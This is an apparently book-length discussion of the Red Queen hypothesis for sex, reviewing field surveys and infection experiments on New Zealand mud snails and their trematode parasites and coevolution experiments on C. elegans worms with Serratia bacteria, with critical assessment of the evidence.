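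Howard and Lively later applied the same reasoning to the parasites. In their simulations, a varied set of clones could replace a sexual parasite population, but coevolution and Muller's ratchet together could prevent this. Bell had noticed that parasitic species are more likely to outcross than their free-living relatives, and a 2015 study of nematode worms found the same pattern.

In 1999 Stuart West, Lively and Andrew Read argued more broadly for pluralism, the view that several of these mechanisms may maintain sex together. The *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* published their paper with more than a dozen commentaries. Lively recalls that when he presented the combined model at an earlier meeting, at least one established researcher saw it as an attempt to make everyone happy.

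The serious objection to a combined theory is that it is harder to refute. A pluralist can attribute sex to harmful mutations if a sexual population has few parasites, and to parasites if its clones have few mutations. Lively replies that tests designed to single out one cause could reject both if each is too weak alone but the two are sufficient together.

That is a fair defence of combined theories in general, but a particular combination still needs to make predictions that its parts do not. Lively admits that the ratchet and Red Queen model is very difficult to test. As evidence, he notes that long-lived snail clones seem most likely to occur where parasites are rare, but parasites alone could produce that pattern. A more informative test would compare clones of the same age and similar present size. If the combined model is right, clones that have gone through repeated epidemics should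 carry more harmful mutations than those that have not.

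## Mud snails: whether sex is commoner where parasites are

If parasites are what stops clones from taking over, clones should already have done so wherever parasites are scarce. Testing this requires a species that breeds both sexually and asexually in many places with different levels of disease. *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, the New Zealand snail in which Gibson and colleagues measured the cost of sex, is one of the few that qualify.

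### The snail and its parasite

The snail is 3 to 6 millimetres long and lives in almost every kind of fresh water in New Zealand. Lively objects to the name "mud snail" in *Contrasting the Ecological Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Through the Looking Glass*, because the animal lives on rocks and plants, often in very clear lakes. Each snail is either sexual or asexual for life, and the two kinds look alike. Some populations contain only asexual females, and others contain both kinds.

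In large surveys, biologists estimate the share of sexual snails by counting males instead of measuring every snail's DNA. They identify males under a microscope by the penis behind the right tentacle. Sexual mothers have about as many sons as daughters, and asexual mothers have hardly any sons, so the share of sexual snails is roughly twice the share of males. If 20 percent of a sample is male, about 40 percent is sexual. The method is less reliable when males are scarce, because a few males may be produced asexually. McKone, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-scale association between parasites and sex in Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, report that more than 95 percent of asexual snails are female. A population with 1 percent males might therefore contain no sexual snails.

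At least 20 species of trematode, a group of parasitic flatworms, infect the snail and sterilize it. Most research concerns one that biologists long called *Microphallus* and now call *Atriophallophorus winterbourni*. Adult worms live and mate in the guts of ducks, apparently without harming them. Their eggs leave in the droppings and sink, and snails swallow them while feeding. An egg hatches inside the snail, and the larva multiplies asexually unless the snail's immune system kills it. Within about three months, hundreds of cysts fill most of the shell and the snail has lost its reproductive organs. The snail stays alive, and the worms can mature only if a duck eats it.

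This parasite has the highest possible virulence, so the objection that most parasites are too mild does not apply. But it must infect more than half of the clones to offset a twofold cost of sex. Up to 80 percent of snails carry the worm in some places, while none do in others, particularly where there are no ducks.

### Surveys of lakes and streams

Lively began studying the snail in the mid-1980s. Michael Winterbourn, who had studied it for his dissertation, had told him that some populations had males, with no obvious pattern to which ones did. Lively sampled 22 lakes and 29 streams, mostly on the South Island, and dissected hundreds of snails from each to record their sex and any trematodes.

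The main ecological explanations of sex made different predictions about where males would be common. The lottery model predicted that they would be more common in streams, which flood unpredictably. The tangled bank hypothesis predicted that they would be more common in lakes, where the snails can be extremely crowded. The Red Queen hypothesis predicted males wherever infection was common. David Lloyd had argued in 1980 that asexuals should dominate where an organism has few biological enemies, so Lively was testing an existing prediction.

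Lively published the results as *Evidence from a New Zealand snail for the maintenance of sex* (1987). Males were more common in lakes than in streams, which counts against the lottery model, but infection predicted their frequency better than habitat did. A survey of 62 lakes, published in 1992, again found more males where more snails were infected.

When Lively combined the surveys, the correlation between the percentage of males and the percentage of snails infected was 0.36 after allowing for habitat, so infection accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in male frequency that habitat leaves unexplained. The correlation between the percentage of males and habitat, after allowing for infection, was 0.21, which was borderline statistically significant. The two correlations are close enough that crowding, or something else that differs between lakes and streams, could still matter.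 More strikingly, no population with a high proportion of males had few or no parasites.

Many of the data points came from a single visit to a single site, so Lively and Jukka Jokela went back to 20 of the best-sampled lakes 10 to 15 years later and took larger samples. Lakes that had been heavily infected generally still were, and lakes with many males still had many. When they averaged the data from the two visits, the correlation between males and infection was 0.47.

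Male frequency stayed stable between visits. A laboratory line of these snails goes through roughly 20 to 30 generations in 20 years, so at a similar pace the lakes had perhaps 10 to 20 generations between visits. That is long enough for clones with a twofold advantage to take over a mixed population, so something was holding them back in the lakes that stayed sexual.

Stream surveys later gave a similar result. In *Geographic variation in sterilizing parasite species and the Red Queen*, King and Lively (2009) surveyed 26 South Island streams and compared the results with a survey from more than 20 years earlier. The association between males and infection was more widespread than the earlier data had shown. Streams contain about 15 species of trematode, and the most common species differs from place to place. The best predictor of sex was the percentage of snails infected by the most common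 local species. This makes sense if one abundant parasite adapts to local snails more than the others do. However, King and Lively chose this measure after comparing several, so it needs testing in other streams.

### Whether asexual snails are just harder to infect

Infection might be rare where clones are common because clones resist it. In that case, how the snails reproduce would determine how much infection there is, and parasites need not affect how common sex is.

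Lively cites field findings against this: males are no more infected than females, and asexual snails are on average no more resistant than sexual females. The correlation in the combined surveys also stays about the same, at 0.37, when only infections in females are counted, so it does not depend on males being easy to infect.

Sexual populations are not less infected than asexual ones, even though the hypothesis implies that sex should reduce infection. Lively attributes this to differences in exposure between lakes. If every population met the same number of parasites, the more varied ones might well have less disease. But some lakes have many infected ducks and others have none, and sexual snails persist only in lakes with many.

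Suppose that a sexual population always has half the infection rate of a clonal one with the same exposure. If parasites are common enough in every lake to infect 60 percent of clones, the infection rate will be 60 percent in asexual lakes and 30 percent in sexual ones, so sex will be negatively associated with infection. If instead parasites would infect only 4 percent of clones in half the lakes and 80 percent in the rest, clones will take over the safer lakes, where 4 percent of them will be infected. Sexual snails will survive in the more dangerous lakes, where 40 percent of them will be infected, so the association will be positive.

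Lively (2001), in *Trematode infection and the distribution and dynamics of parthenogenetic snail populations*, reached the same conclusion with a model of matching-alleles infection. The model predicted more infection in asexual populations if risk varies little between places and is close to the level at which selection starts to favour sex, but more infection in sexual populations if risk varies a lot. Infection varied widely among 95 real snail populations, with a few far above the rest, so the model predicted a positive association between infection and sex. It also predicted that the proportion of sexual snails would vary most around the level of risk at which selection starts to favour sex. In the snail data, this variation rose sharply at intermediate levels of infection.

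### Crowding and the search for mates

Population density could produce the correlation without parasites having any effect on sex. Parasites spread more easily in dense populations. According to the reproductive assurance hypothesis, asexual females have an advantage in sparse populations because they don't need a mate, while sexual snails may fail to find one. Dense populations would then have both more infection and more sexual reproduction.

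Lively designed the 1992 survey to test this by also recording snail density. Denser populations had somewhat more infection, but the relationship was only marginally significant. The survey did not support the idea that sparse populations are asexual because mates are scarce, and the association between sex and infection remained.

### From the shallows to deep water

Lakes differ in many ways that a survey does not record, but the proportion of sexual snails also changes over a short distance within Lake Alexandrina, on the South Island. Jokela found that about 90 percent of snails at the shallow margins are sexual, compared with less than 10 percent in the vegetation 5 to 6 metres down, although nothing prevents snails from moving between these depths.

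Infection follows the same gradient. It occasionally exceeds 50 percent at the margins but is typically well below 10 percent in deeper water. Jokela and Lively marked the depth with buoys and saw dabbling ducks feeding in less than 2 metres of water and diving ducks mainly at 1 to 3 metres. They saw no ducks feeding at 4 to 6 metres. A worm in a deep-water snail is therefore unlikely to reach a duck and leave descendants. If so, the parasite population should adapt to shallow-water snails, and clones in deep water should be largely free of the parasite.

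In 1996 Lively and Jokela reported an experiment that seemed to fit. Parasites from Lake Alexandrina infected the lake's shallow-water snails much more readily than its deep-water snails, whatever depth the parasites came from. This could be because the parasites had adapted to the shallow-water snails, or because those snails were easier for any parasite to infect. Parasites from another lake can help distinguish these explanations, because they have not adapted to Lake Alexandrina's snails. They should infect snails from both depths equally if local adaptation causes the difference, and infect shallow-water snails more if those snails are easier to infect in general.

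Two such experiments gave opposite results. In *Experimental test for a co-evolutionary hotspot in a host–parasite interaction*, Lively, Delph and colleagues (2008) exposed snails from three depths of Lake Alexandrina to parasites from that lake and from two remote lakes. Shallow-water snails were more susceptible to parasites from all three lakes, which suggests that they are more vulnerable to infection in general. The Lake Alexandrina parasites infected the snails better than the foreign parasites did, which shows local adaptation, but this did not explain the difference between depths.

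In *The geographic mosaic of sex and the Red Queen*, King, Delph and colleagues (2009) took snails from shallow and deep water in Lake Alexandrina and Lake Kaniere, which are on opposite sides of the Southern Alps. They exposed all four groups to parasite eggs from duck droppings collected at each lake. In both lakes, shallow-water snails were more infected than deep-water ones, but only when the parasites came from their own lake.

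Lively rejected general vulnerability because of the King experiment, in a review that does not discuss the 2008 result. The King experiment has the stronger design, because it repeated the comparison in a second lake. It is hard to see why the shallow-water snails of each lake would be vulnerable only to that lake's worms unless the worms had adapted to them. But the case against general vulnerability depends on not finding a difference with foreign parasites, and an experiment can miss a real difference. The 2008 team found one with parasites from two lakes. General vulnerability and local adaptation by the worms may both exist and vary in strength. If shallow-water snails are easier to infect in general, reverse causation becomes a concern again within the lake, because most of those snails are sexual.

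The movement of infected snails may also explain part of the infection gradient. Feijen, Buser and colleagues (2023), in *Parasite infection and the movement of the aquatic snail Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, laid ten 5-metre mesh tubes on the sloping bed of Lake Alexandrina, from a depth of 0.8 metres to 2.8 metres. They released about 800 snails at the deep end of each tube and sealed the tubes into sections after 11 days, too soon for new infections to develop. One tube had a construction fault, so they used nine.

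About 11 percent of the released snails carried *A. winterbourni*. The infection rate was 35 percent in the shallowest sections and 3 to 6 percent in the middle and deep sections. The team estimated that 89 percent of the infected snails had moved to the shallowest section, compared with 27 percent of all snails. Snails infected with *Notocotylus*, a trematode whose larvae swim out of the snail, did not show this pattern. *A. winterbourni* may be making its host move towards the ducks, although Feijen and colleagues have not ruled out every other explanation.

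So the amount of infection at a given depth is a poor measure of the risk of catching it there. A margin could have three times as many infected snails as its surroundings even if snails were no more likely to become infected there. The cross-infection experiments avoid this problem because the researchers controlled the exposure. Movement up and down a slope also can't explain differences between whole lakes.

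### Eighteen sites around a small lake

McKone and colleagues looked for the association in Lake Grasmere, which is a tenth the size of Lake Alexandrina. In January 2014 they collected about 100 adult snails from each of 18 sites around the shore, 150 to 200 metres apart. All the snails came from rocks less than about half a metre below the surface, so movement between depths is unlikely to have caused the differences between sites.

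The proportion of males ranged from zero at five sites to 26 percent at one, which implies that about half the snails at that site were sexual. Infection ranged from zero to 14 percent. Sites with more infection tended to have a higher proportion of males, with a rank correlation of 0.59, or 0.64 when only infections in females were counted. The correlation was 0.54 for infection by *Microphallus* alone.

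These correlations are stronger than those in the surveys of whole lakes and streams, but they rest on only 91 infected snails out of 1,800, an average of five per site. Males were also particularly common at six neighbouring sites along the steep, forested northeast shore. If something else about that shore suits sexual snails, the six sites count as closer to one piece of evidence than six. McKone and colleagues suggest that ducks may use some parts of the lake more than others, but the available bird counts divide the lake into only five zones.

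A more basic difficulty is that the infection rates in Lake Grasmere are far too low to offset a twofold cost of sex. Even if 14 percent of the clones at a site were sterile and none of the sexual snails were, the clones would still leave 1.72 times as many daughters per female. A correlation between sex and parasites cannot show that the parasites do enough harm to maintain sex where they are common.

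The infection rate in one January sample may understate the harm parasites do. Infected snails may die sooner than healthy ones, and they are more likely to feed after sunrise, when ducks can catch them. Snails that have died or been eaten are missing from the sample. Lively adds that infection varies greatly from year to year, even within one lake. An occasional severe epidemic could hold clones back, as in the models of varying virulence, and a sample from a quiet year would show little sign of it. Only repeated sampling could show whether such epidemics happen in Lake Grasmere.

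### How strong a correlation to expect

The correlations in these surveys are mostly modest, and it is unclear how strong they should be if the hypothesis is right. In *Causation without correlation*, Lively, Xu and Ben-Ami (2021) simulated 20 populations in which only parasites kept the hosts genetically varied. Each population started with nine clones that differed in fertility, and without parasites the most fertile clone eliminated the others. The simulations ran for 2,100 generations with many combinations of virulence and parasite reproduction. The researchers then compared genetic variety with infection across the 20 populations, as a field biologist would.

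The correlation was strongly positive only for some intermediate values. Elsewhere it was weak, and sometimes negative, even though parasites were maintaining the variety. When parasites were fairly virulent, they kept the hosts varied, and this variety reduced infection. When they were extremely virulent, the frequencies of the clones cycled so widely that a population could consist mainly of one genotype when sampled.

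With 20 populations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and the correlation across the 20 resampled lakes was only just above that. By this reasoning, a slightly weaker result would not have been a reason to abandon the hypothesis. However, the simulated hosts were all clones, and the researchers extend the conclusion to sex only by analogy.

The simulations also make the hypothesis harder to refute. Lively wrote in 2009 that the lake survey "could easily have falsified the hypothesis". But if parasites can maintain variety without producing a correlation, finding no correlation would have been much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than he implied. The positive results are still useful evidence, because the predictions of the lottery model and reproductive assurance failed in the same lakes and streams.

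### Where the clones come from

Asexual lineages of *P. antipodarum* have arisen from sexual snails on many separate occasions, according to *Whole-Genome Sequence of Potamopyrgus antipodarum* (Jalinsky, McElroy and colleagues, 2025). Most other asexual animals originated in a cross between two species, but these snails apparently did not, so a sexual population can produce clones without contact with another species. It is therefore unlikely that sexual populations of this snail generally survive because they have never produced a clone, in which case parasites would not be needed to explain their survival.

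Researchers sequenced the genome of a sexual snail from an inbred line that began with a female from Lake Alexandrina. They unexpectedly found that an ancestor of the species had doubled its whole genome after the species split from its closest known relatives. In 3,040 groups of related genes, this snail has two copies and two related species have one each. Each relative was the one with the extra copy in fewer than 500 groups. Biologists classify sexual snails as having two sets of chromosomes, but most of the genome still looks like four sets. Parts of it have already lost the extra copies.

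Jalinsky and colleagues suggest that the doubling may help explain why this species, alone in its large family, has become asexual. Spare copies of genes could hide the harmful mutations that build up in a clone. Different lineages may have lost different copies, which could make offspring from crosses between them less viable and give an advantage to females that reproduce asexually. Nobody has yet shown that either happens in these snails.

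The snail is a demanding test of the Red Queen hypothesis because new clones arise often, and a varied enough set of clones removes the advantage of sex. King, Jokela and Lively (2011), in *Parasites, sex, and clonal diversity in natural snail populations*, found that streams with more infection had more varied clones and more sexual snails. Infection explained more of the variety in clones than the number of sexual snails nearby did. The reverse would be expected if the variety came mainly from new mutations, because sexual snails produce the new clones. This fits selection against common clones, but it also means that sexual snails in the most infected streams compete with the most varied clones, against which sex gives the least advantage.

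## Mud snails: whether parasites bring down common clones

A survey that compares whole populations cannot show that a parasite made a clone rarer. Under the Red Queen hypothesis, the worms must be best at infecting snails from their own lake because they have adapted to the clones that are common there. Those clones must then decline, and sexual snails must benefit as a result. Lively and several colleagues have been testing these steps since the late 1980s.

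### Worms that do best in their own lake

Lively needed worm eggs to compare how well worms infect local and foreign snails. The eggs normally come from ducks, and nobody had completed the worm's life cycle in a laboratory. On a friend's advice, he fed cysts from infected snails to laboratory mice, washed their droppings and gave the slurry to healthy snails. He recalls in *Self- / Non-Self-Recognition and Local Adaptation* that the method seemed very unlikely to work, but the snails became infected.

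Lively's first experiment, published in 1989, used Lake Alexandrina and Lake Mapourika, on opposite sides of the Southern Alps. He exposed snails from each lake to worms from both, and the worms were much better at infecting snails from their own lake. The second experiment used three lakes west of the mountains. Two were less than 10 kilometres apart, and he expected worms moving between them to weaken any local adaptation. But the worms from all three lakes were best at infecting snails from their own lake, and the distance between lakes made no difference.

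This suggests strong selection on the worm's infection genes. Osnas and Lively (2005), in *Immune response to sympatric and allopatric parasites in a snail-trematode interaction*, describe the worm as a single outbred species with high gene flow among South Island populations. That much mixing should otherwise erase differences between lakes.

Lively and colleagues later pooled every infection experiment on the two species, published or not, and confirmed the pattern across 32 comparisons (*Host sex and local adaptation by parasites in a snail-trematode interaction*, 2004). They also found that asexual snails resist worms from other lakes better than sexual snails do, but that local worms have overcome this resistance. A new clone may therefore multiply faster than sexual snails and at first resist infection better, but lose that resistance as the local worms adapt to it.

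The worms adapt to local snails, although the snails could equally well have become resistant to local worms. Lively thinks the worms adapt because infection depends on matching alleles, which favours worms that match the most common local snails. Biologists often point to the parasites' shorter generations instead, but Lively notes that parasites also become locally adapted in models that give both sides equal generation times.

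The cross-infections alone do not prove this. Worms could become locally adapted by exploiting something that all the snails in a lake share, and common clones would then be in no more danger than rare ones.

### The time-lag objection

In 1995 Mark Dybdahl and Lively compared infection in the most common clone with infection in the other snails in four natural populations. The most common clone had more than its share of infections in one population, less than its share in two, and about its share in the fourth.

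Infection lags behind changes in a clone's numbers, so a clone may have more infections than expected, fewer, or the expected number, depending on the stage of the cycle. The hypothesis could therefore be right even though its prediction held in only one of four populations. The obvious objection is that sampling more populations cannot disprove a hypothesis that allows all three results.

However, the lag means that if a clone spreads this year, its share of infections should rise later, which biologists can check by following the same clones over time. The summary of a research grant to Lively calls it a critical prediction that parasites preferentially attack clones that were common in the recent past.

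In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively summarize a five-year test they published in 1998. They worked at Lake Poerua, on the South Island, where all the snails are asexual. Each summer from 1992 to 1996, they used variants of several enzymes to identify the clones in a random sample of snails, and recorded which snails had worms. Four clones each made up more than 15 percent of the population in at least one year. More than 100 rare clones made up the rest.

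Dybdahl and Lively found that when a clone became more common between one summer and the next, its share of the infections tended to increase over the following year. They found no significant correlation between the two changes within the same year, although there would be one if the worms infected clones simply in proportion to their numbers. Their computer model of coevolution had predicted both results.

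This is a good answer to the objection, because the delayed correlation could easily have been absent. But it rests on few data. Five summers provide at most three delayed comparisons per clone, or twelve for the four common clones, and these are not independent, because one clone's share can rise only if another's falls. The correlation also covers only half of the cycle, since it shows that infection followed the common clones, but not that infection caused their decline.

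### Whether common clones are simply weak

In a laboratory test in the same study, the worms infected the four common clones more easily than a group of 40 rare ones. This difference could arise even if being common doesn't make a clone easier to infect. Some clones might compete well for food but resist infection poorly, perhaps because the two abilities trade off. They would become common because they compete well, and they would be heavily infected even when rare.

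If so, common clones should also be more vulnerable to worms that have never encountered them. In January 1997 Lively and Dybdahl exposed Poerua snails to the eggs of worms from Poerua and from Lake Ianthe, about 80 kilometres to the south, where Poerua's common clones do not occur. They obtained a third set of eggs by feeding cysts from both lakes to mice, so that about half the eggs should have been hybrids. The snails spent 24 days with the eggs, and the researchers dissected a sample of the snails about three months later.

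| Source of the worms | Common clones infected | Rare clones infected |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Poerua | 86% | 66% |
| Lake Ianthe | 14% | 8% |
| Both lakes, including hybrids | 24% | 28% |

Only the difference with Poerua worms was statistically significant, and Lively and Dybdahl concluded that the common clones suffered because they were common. The Ianthe result supports this less firmly than it seems to, because so few snails were infected that a real difference could have gone undetected. Ianthe worms infected 17 of 125 snails from common clones and 10 of 125 from rare ones, so the common clones were still 1.7 times as likely to be infected. Most of that gap came from a single clone, without which the figures were 9.5 and 8 percent. The mixed worms are better evidence because they infected about 65 snails, and they infected rare clones slightly more often than common ones, which a general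 weakness in common clones cannot explain.

When exposed to Poerua worms, 34 percent of snails from rare clones escaped infection, compared with 14 percent from common clones. Since the worm sterilizes its host, this difference would more than make up for the twofold cost of sex if sexual snails escaped as often as rare clones did. But the rare clones in this experiment were asexual too, so they had the benefit of being rare without producing males.

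### The fall of common clones

Jokela, Dybdahl and Lively (2009), in *The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution*, followed a mixed population of sexual and asexual snails. Within 7 to 10 years, clones that had been rare almost completely replaced the most common ones in two habitats. The sexual snails persisted throughout.

At the start of the study, the common clones were more resistant to infection than other snails. They later became more susceptible to local worms but not to worms from elsewhere. A clone's genes hardly change in ten years, so this shift is hard to explain unless the local worms evolved. The clones are also less likely to have simply weakened with age, for instance by accumulating harmful mutations, because that would probably have made them more susceptible to all worms.

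If worms cause the turnover, it should be faster where infection is more common. Paczesniak and colleagues (2014), in *Faster clonal turnover in high-infection habitats provides evidence for parasite-mediated selection*, compared snails collected at three depths in Lake Alexandrina in 2003 and 2007, and found that clones turned over faster where infection was more common. But depth also affects food, waves and predators, any of which might cause one clone to replace another.

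A laboratory experiment can rule out such causes. In *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, Koskella and Lively (2009) set up populations of several clones and let them evolve for six generations, some with worms and some without. The genotype that was most common at the start declined only in the populations with worms, where it also became easier for the worms evolving alongside it to infect.

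The worm-free populations show that parasites caused the decline. A genotype that was unusually vulnerable from the start would also have declined, but we would not expect it to become more vulnerable during the experiment. This is the best evidence that the worms can bring down a common clone. All the snails were asexual, so the experiment could not test whether sexual snails would have replaced the clone.

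### Sexual and asexual females in the same lake

Vergara, Jokela and Lively (2014), in *Infection dynamics in coexisting sexual and asexual host populations*, compared infection in sexual and asexual snails at four sites in Lake Alexandrina over five years. At most sites and in most years, the asexual snails were more infected. At times, the proportion of females free of worms was more than twice as high among sexual snails, enough to cancel a twofold cost of sex while the difference lasted.

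From 2001 to 2005, an average of 53 percent of asexual females and 42 percent of sexual females were infected (Gibson 2018, *Evolution 2018, Dobzhansky Prize Talk*). Gibson and others then sampled six sites in the lake from 2012 to 2016 and found that infection was now more common in sexual females, at 26 percent compared with 10 percent of asexual females. Asexual snails fell from 35 percent of the females sampled in the first period to 23 percent in the second.

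If the asexuals were less infected in the second period because they had become rare, they should now start to spread. Testing this prediction helps address the time-lag objection, which can be raised again here because both heavy infection among the asexuals in the first period and light infection in the second counted in favour of the hypothesis. *Periodic, parasite-mediated selection for and against sex* (Gibson, Delph and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of the prediction in the lake and in outdoor tanks.

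In the lake, the asexual share rose from 11.5 to 29.8 percent during the second period. In the experiment that had measured the cost of sex, the team had set up six tanks each year without added parasites and six more with added worm eggs. In the tanks with added eggs, 31 percent of the sexual snails became infected, compared with 11 percent of the asexual ones. The asexual share rose in one generation from 28 percent to 52 percent in these tanks and to 46 percent in the tanks without added eggs.

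The difference between the two sets of tanks was only marginally significant, but it is about as large as the infection rates would lead one to expect. Gibson estimated the cost of sex without added parasites at 2.18. If infected snails leave no offspring, the clones' advantage in the exposed tanks should be

2.18 × (1 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.31) = 2.81,

and an advantage of 2.81 would take the asexuals from 28 to 52 percent. Gibson's own model put the advantage somewhat higher, at about 3.15, with a wide margin of error.

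In the tanks, the worms put sexual snails at a disadvantage, as the hypothesis predicts when clones are rare. The case that worms favour sex when clones are common still depends on infection rates in the lake, as there is no matching tank experiment.

### Whether the worms do enough harm

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from the decline of common clones to the survival of sex. Selection against common clones can keep replacing one clone with another without reducing the number of asexual snails as a whole. In the field study by Jokela and colleagues, other clones replaced the common ones. In the streams that King and colleagues surveyed, clones were more varied when infection was high, which is consistent with the same pattern.

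Average infection rates in Lake Alexandrina were too low to offset a twofold cost of sex, even in the years when the asexuals were more infected. With 42 percent of the sexuals sterilized, parasites would have to sterilize 71 percent of the asexuals to cancel the cost, but they sterilized an average of 53 percent. At those rates, asexual females leave 0.94 daughters for every 0.58 that sexual females leave, so the ratio of asexuals to sexuals grows 1.6-fold per generation.

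The periods that Vergara and colleagues found worst for the clones may not offset the clones' gains at average infection rates. When sexual females are twice as likely as clonal females to be free of worms, the clones stop gaining but keep their earlier gains. To cancel the clones' gain from one generation at average rates, sexual females would have to be about 3.2 times as likely to be free of worms in another generation.

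Over the two sampling periods combined, Gibson and colleagues found no difference in average infection between sexual and asexual females. The asexuals' infection rate varied much more, with a standard deviation about equal to its mean, compared with two thirds of the mean for the sexuals. This variation hurts a clone just as varying virulence does, but on its own it has to be extreme to offset a twofold cost of sex. If half the sexuals are infected in every generation, clones whose infection rate alternates between 10 and 90 percent have the same average and still increase relative to the sexuals, but they decrease if the rate alternates between 5 and 95 percent.

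Yet the asexual share fell between the two periods, although these averages imply it should have risen. A severe epidemic may have occurred between 2005 and 2012, when neither study was sampling. The samples also miss infected snails that had died or been eaten. Part of the decline could come from comparing four sites with six.

The later rise is just as hard to explain by worms alone. When the asexual share went from 11.5 to 29.8 percent, the ratio of asexuals to sexuals increased 3.3-fold. A twofold advantage would increase it fourfold in two generations, and the snails probably had at least four generations during the four-year sampling period. Infection was also lower among the asexuals at the time, which should have made their share rise faster. Either something besides the worms was holding the clones back, or sexual snails were arriving from other parts of the lake.

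The sexual share at these sites kept changing, although Jalinsky and colleagues describe it as stable within lakes. In the latest figures from Gibson's 2018 talk, which cover five sites, asexuals made up 46 percent. If the hypothesis is right, infection among asexuals should rise from that point, and their share should fall again.

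## Experiments in which hosts and parasites evolve together

If a host and its parasite have short generations, biologists can remove the parasite in the laboratory, or stop it from evolving, and see whether sexual hosts decline. Nobody can run this test on the snails and worms in Lake Alexandrina.

The most informative experiments compare three sets of host populations. The first lives without the parasite, which shows how quickly sex declines when nothing offsets its disadvantage. In the second, researchers expose every generation to the same parasite strain, taken from a stock that does not evolve. In the third, they pass on parasites from infected hosts, so hosts and parasites can evolve in response to each other.

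These experiments need a control in which the parasite does not evolve, because a new disease might favour sex only while the hosts adapt to it, as new food and salt did in Becks and Agrawal's rotifers. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts that sex will stay common only if the parasite keeps evolving.

### Worms that can mate or self

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long, suits this design because its rate of outcrossing can evolve. Its populations consist of males and hermaphrodites. A hermaphrodite can fertilize its own eggs or mate with a male, but two hermaphrodites cannot mate with each other. Selfed offspring are almost all hermaphrodites, while half of outcrossed offspring are male, so outcrossing has the usual cost of males. The share of males, *m*, also shows how the worms are breeding, because the outcrossing rate is

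2(*m* − 0.0015),

where the small correction allows for the few males that selfing produces. With 10 percent males, the outcrossing rate is about 20 percent.

Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex*, exposed the worm to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill a worm within 24 hours of being eaten. They used three kinds of worm. Ordinary worms could self or mate, and had an outcrossing rate of about 20 to 30 percent. Selfing worms had a mutation that prevented outcrossing. Outcrossing worms had a mutation that stops hermaphrodites from making sperm, which in effect turns them into females. All came from an inbred strain with very little genetic variation, so the researchers first added variation with a chemical that causes mutations. They put five populations of each kind through each of the three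 treatments for 30 generations.

Slowinski (2017), in the doctoral thesis *How Parasites Affect, and Are Affected by, Host Physiology, Behavior, and Breeding System*, describes the procedure for exposing worms to the parasitic bacterium *Serratia*. Each dish had *Serratia* on one side and harmless food bacteria on the other. About 750 worms started on the *Serratia* side and had to crawl through the parasite to reach the food. Four days later, the researchers moved about 750 worms from the food side to a new dish, so worms left descendants only if they survived or avoided the parasite. In the coevolution treatment, the researchers also took *Serratia* from the bodies of dead worms to grow for the next dish, so the bacteria left descendants only if they killed worms.

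In the ordinary worms, outcrossing rose from 20 percent to more than 70 percent within eight generations, whether or not the parasite could evolve. Outcrossing then stayed high until the end of the experiment in worms exposed to the coevolving parasite, but in those exposed to the fixed parasite it declined steadily to the level of the worms that met no live parasite.

All five selfing populations that coevolved with *Serratia* died out within 20 generations. No other population died out, including the selfing populations exposed to the fixed parasite, although both groups started with the same strain.

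Morran and colleagues then exposed ancestral and evolved worms to ancestral and evolved bacteria and counted the deaths after 24 hours. The coevolved bacteria had become more infectious, killing more of the ancestral worms than the original bacteria did. In the three selfing populations that lasted beyond ten generations, the death rate had more than tripled by generation ten. The ordinary worms had kept pace with the bacteria. They died at about the same rate at the end of the experiment as at the start, and at a lower rate than their ancestors did when exposed to the same evolved bacteria. The death rate of the outcrossing worms had fallen.

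The evolved bacteria killed the selfing worms of generation ten at a higher rate than they killed those worms' ancestors. This is hard to explain by a failure to adapt alone, because the two rates should have been equal if the worms had not changed. The bacteria may have adapted to whichever genotypes had become common in each selfing population, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts. Or the worms may have deteriorated, for instance by accumulating harmful mutations.

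The timing of the deaths supports the idea that outcrossing helped the worms adapt. In *Temporal dynamics of outcrossing and host mortality rates in host-pathogen experimental coevolution*, Morran, Parrish and colleagues (2012) found that deaths among the ordinary worms increased over the first ten generations, when outcrossing started from a low level, and decreased after outcrossing had risen. In worms that had to outcross from the beginning, deaths decreased during the first ten generations and stayed low.

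### Adding selfing worms to an outcrossing population

A population that outcrosses more because of parasites might still be invaded by worms that can self. Slowinski, Morran and colleagues (2016) tested this by adding about 5 percent ordinary hermaphrodites to populations of worms that had to mate. They followed 12 populations in each of the three treatments for 33 generations. They had first bred the allele that permits selfing into each population's genetic background through seven rounds of crossing, so that the invaders would not differ from the residents in other important ways. Each group of invaders descended from a single hermaphrodite.

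Without a live parasite, selfing spread quickly. With the fixed parasite, it was still uncommon after ten generations but then increased rapidly. With the coevolving parasite, it remained rare and accounted for about 5 percent of reproduction at the end. This experiment addresses the original puzzle more directly than the first, because it shows a coevolving parasite preventing a mutant with a numerical advantage from taking over.

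However, *Serratia* is an unusually deadly parasite, and the strain used in both experiments kills about 90 percent of the worms. In *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) repeated the invasion for 24 generations with that strain and three others, one similarly deadly and two milder. Selfing spread in all the populations exposed to heat-killed parasites or to live parasites that were kept from evolving. When the parasites could evolve, selfing remained rare in populations exposed to the two deadly strains but spread in those exposed to the two milder ones. These results agree with the models in which only a very harmful parasite can offset a twofold cost of sex.

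The level of virulence needed to keep selfing from spreading is less clear, because virulence changed during the experiment. By generation 22, one of the milder strains killed its worms at a rate no longer significantly different from that of the deadly strains, but selfing had still spread among those worms. Perhaps the parasite must be deadly in the early generations, before selfing worms can multiply.

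Slowinski and colleagues suggest that several milder parasites might together maintain outcrossing. Experiments on mixed infections have not yet shown that milder strains have this combined effect. When Smith, Gresham and colleagues exposed *C. elegans* to different *Serratia* strains at the same time, a highly virulent strain caused many deaths regardless of which other strain was present.

### Why there were more males

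Outcrossing could increase because hermaphrodites evolve a greater tendency to mate. Slowinski tested this by putting single hermaphrodites with single males for 48 hours and counting the sons among their offspring. After 24 generations of coevolution, hermaphrodites were no more likely to outcross than those from populations without a live parasite. A two-hour exposure to *Serratia* made no difference either.

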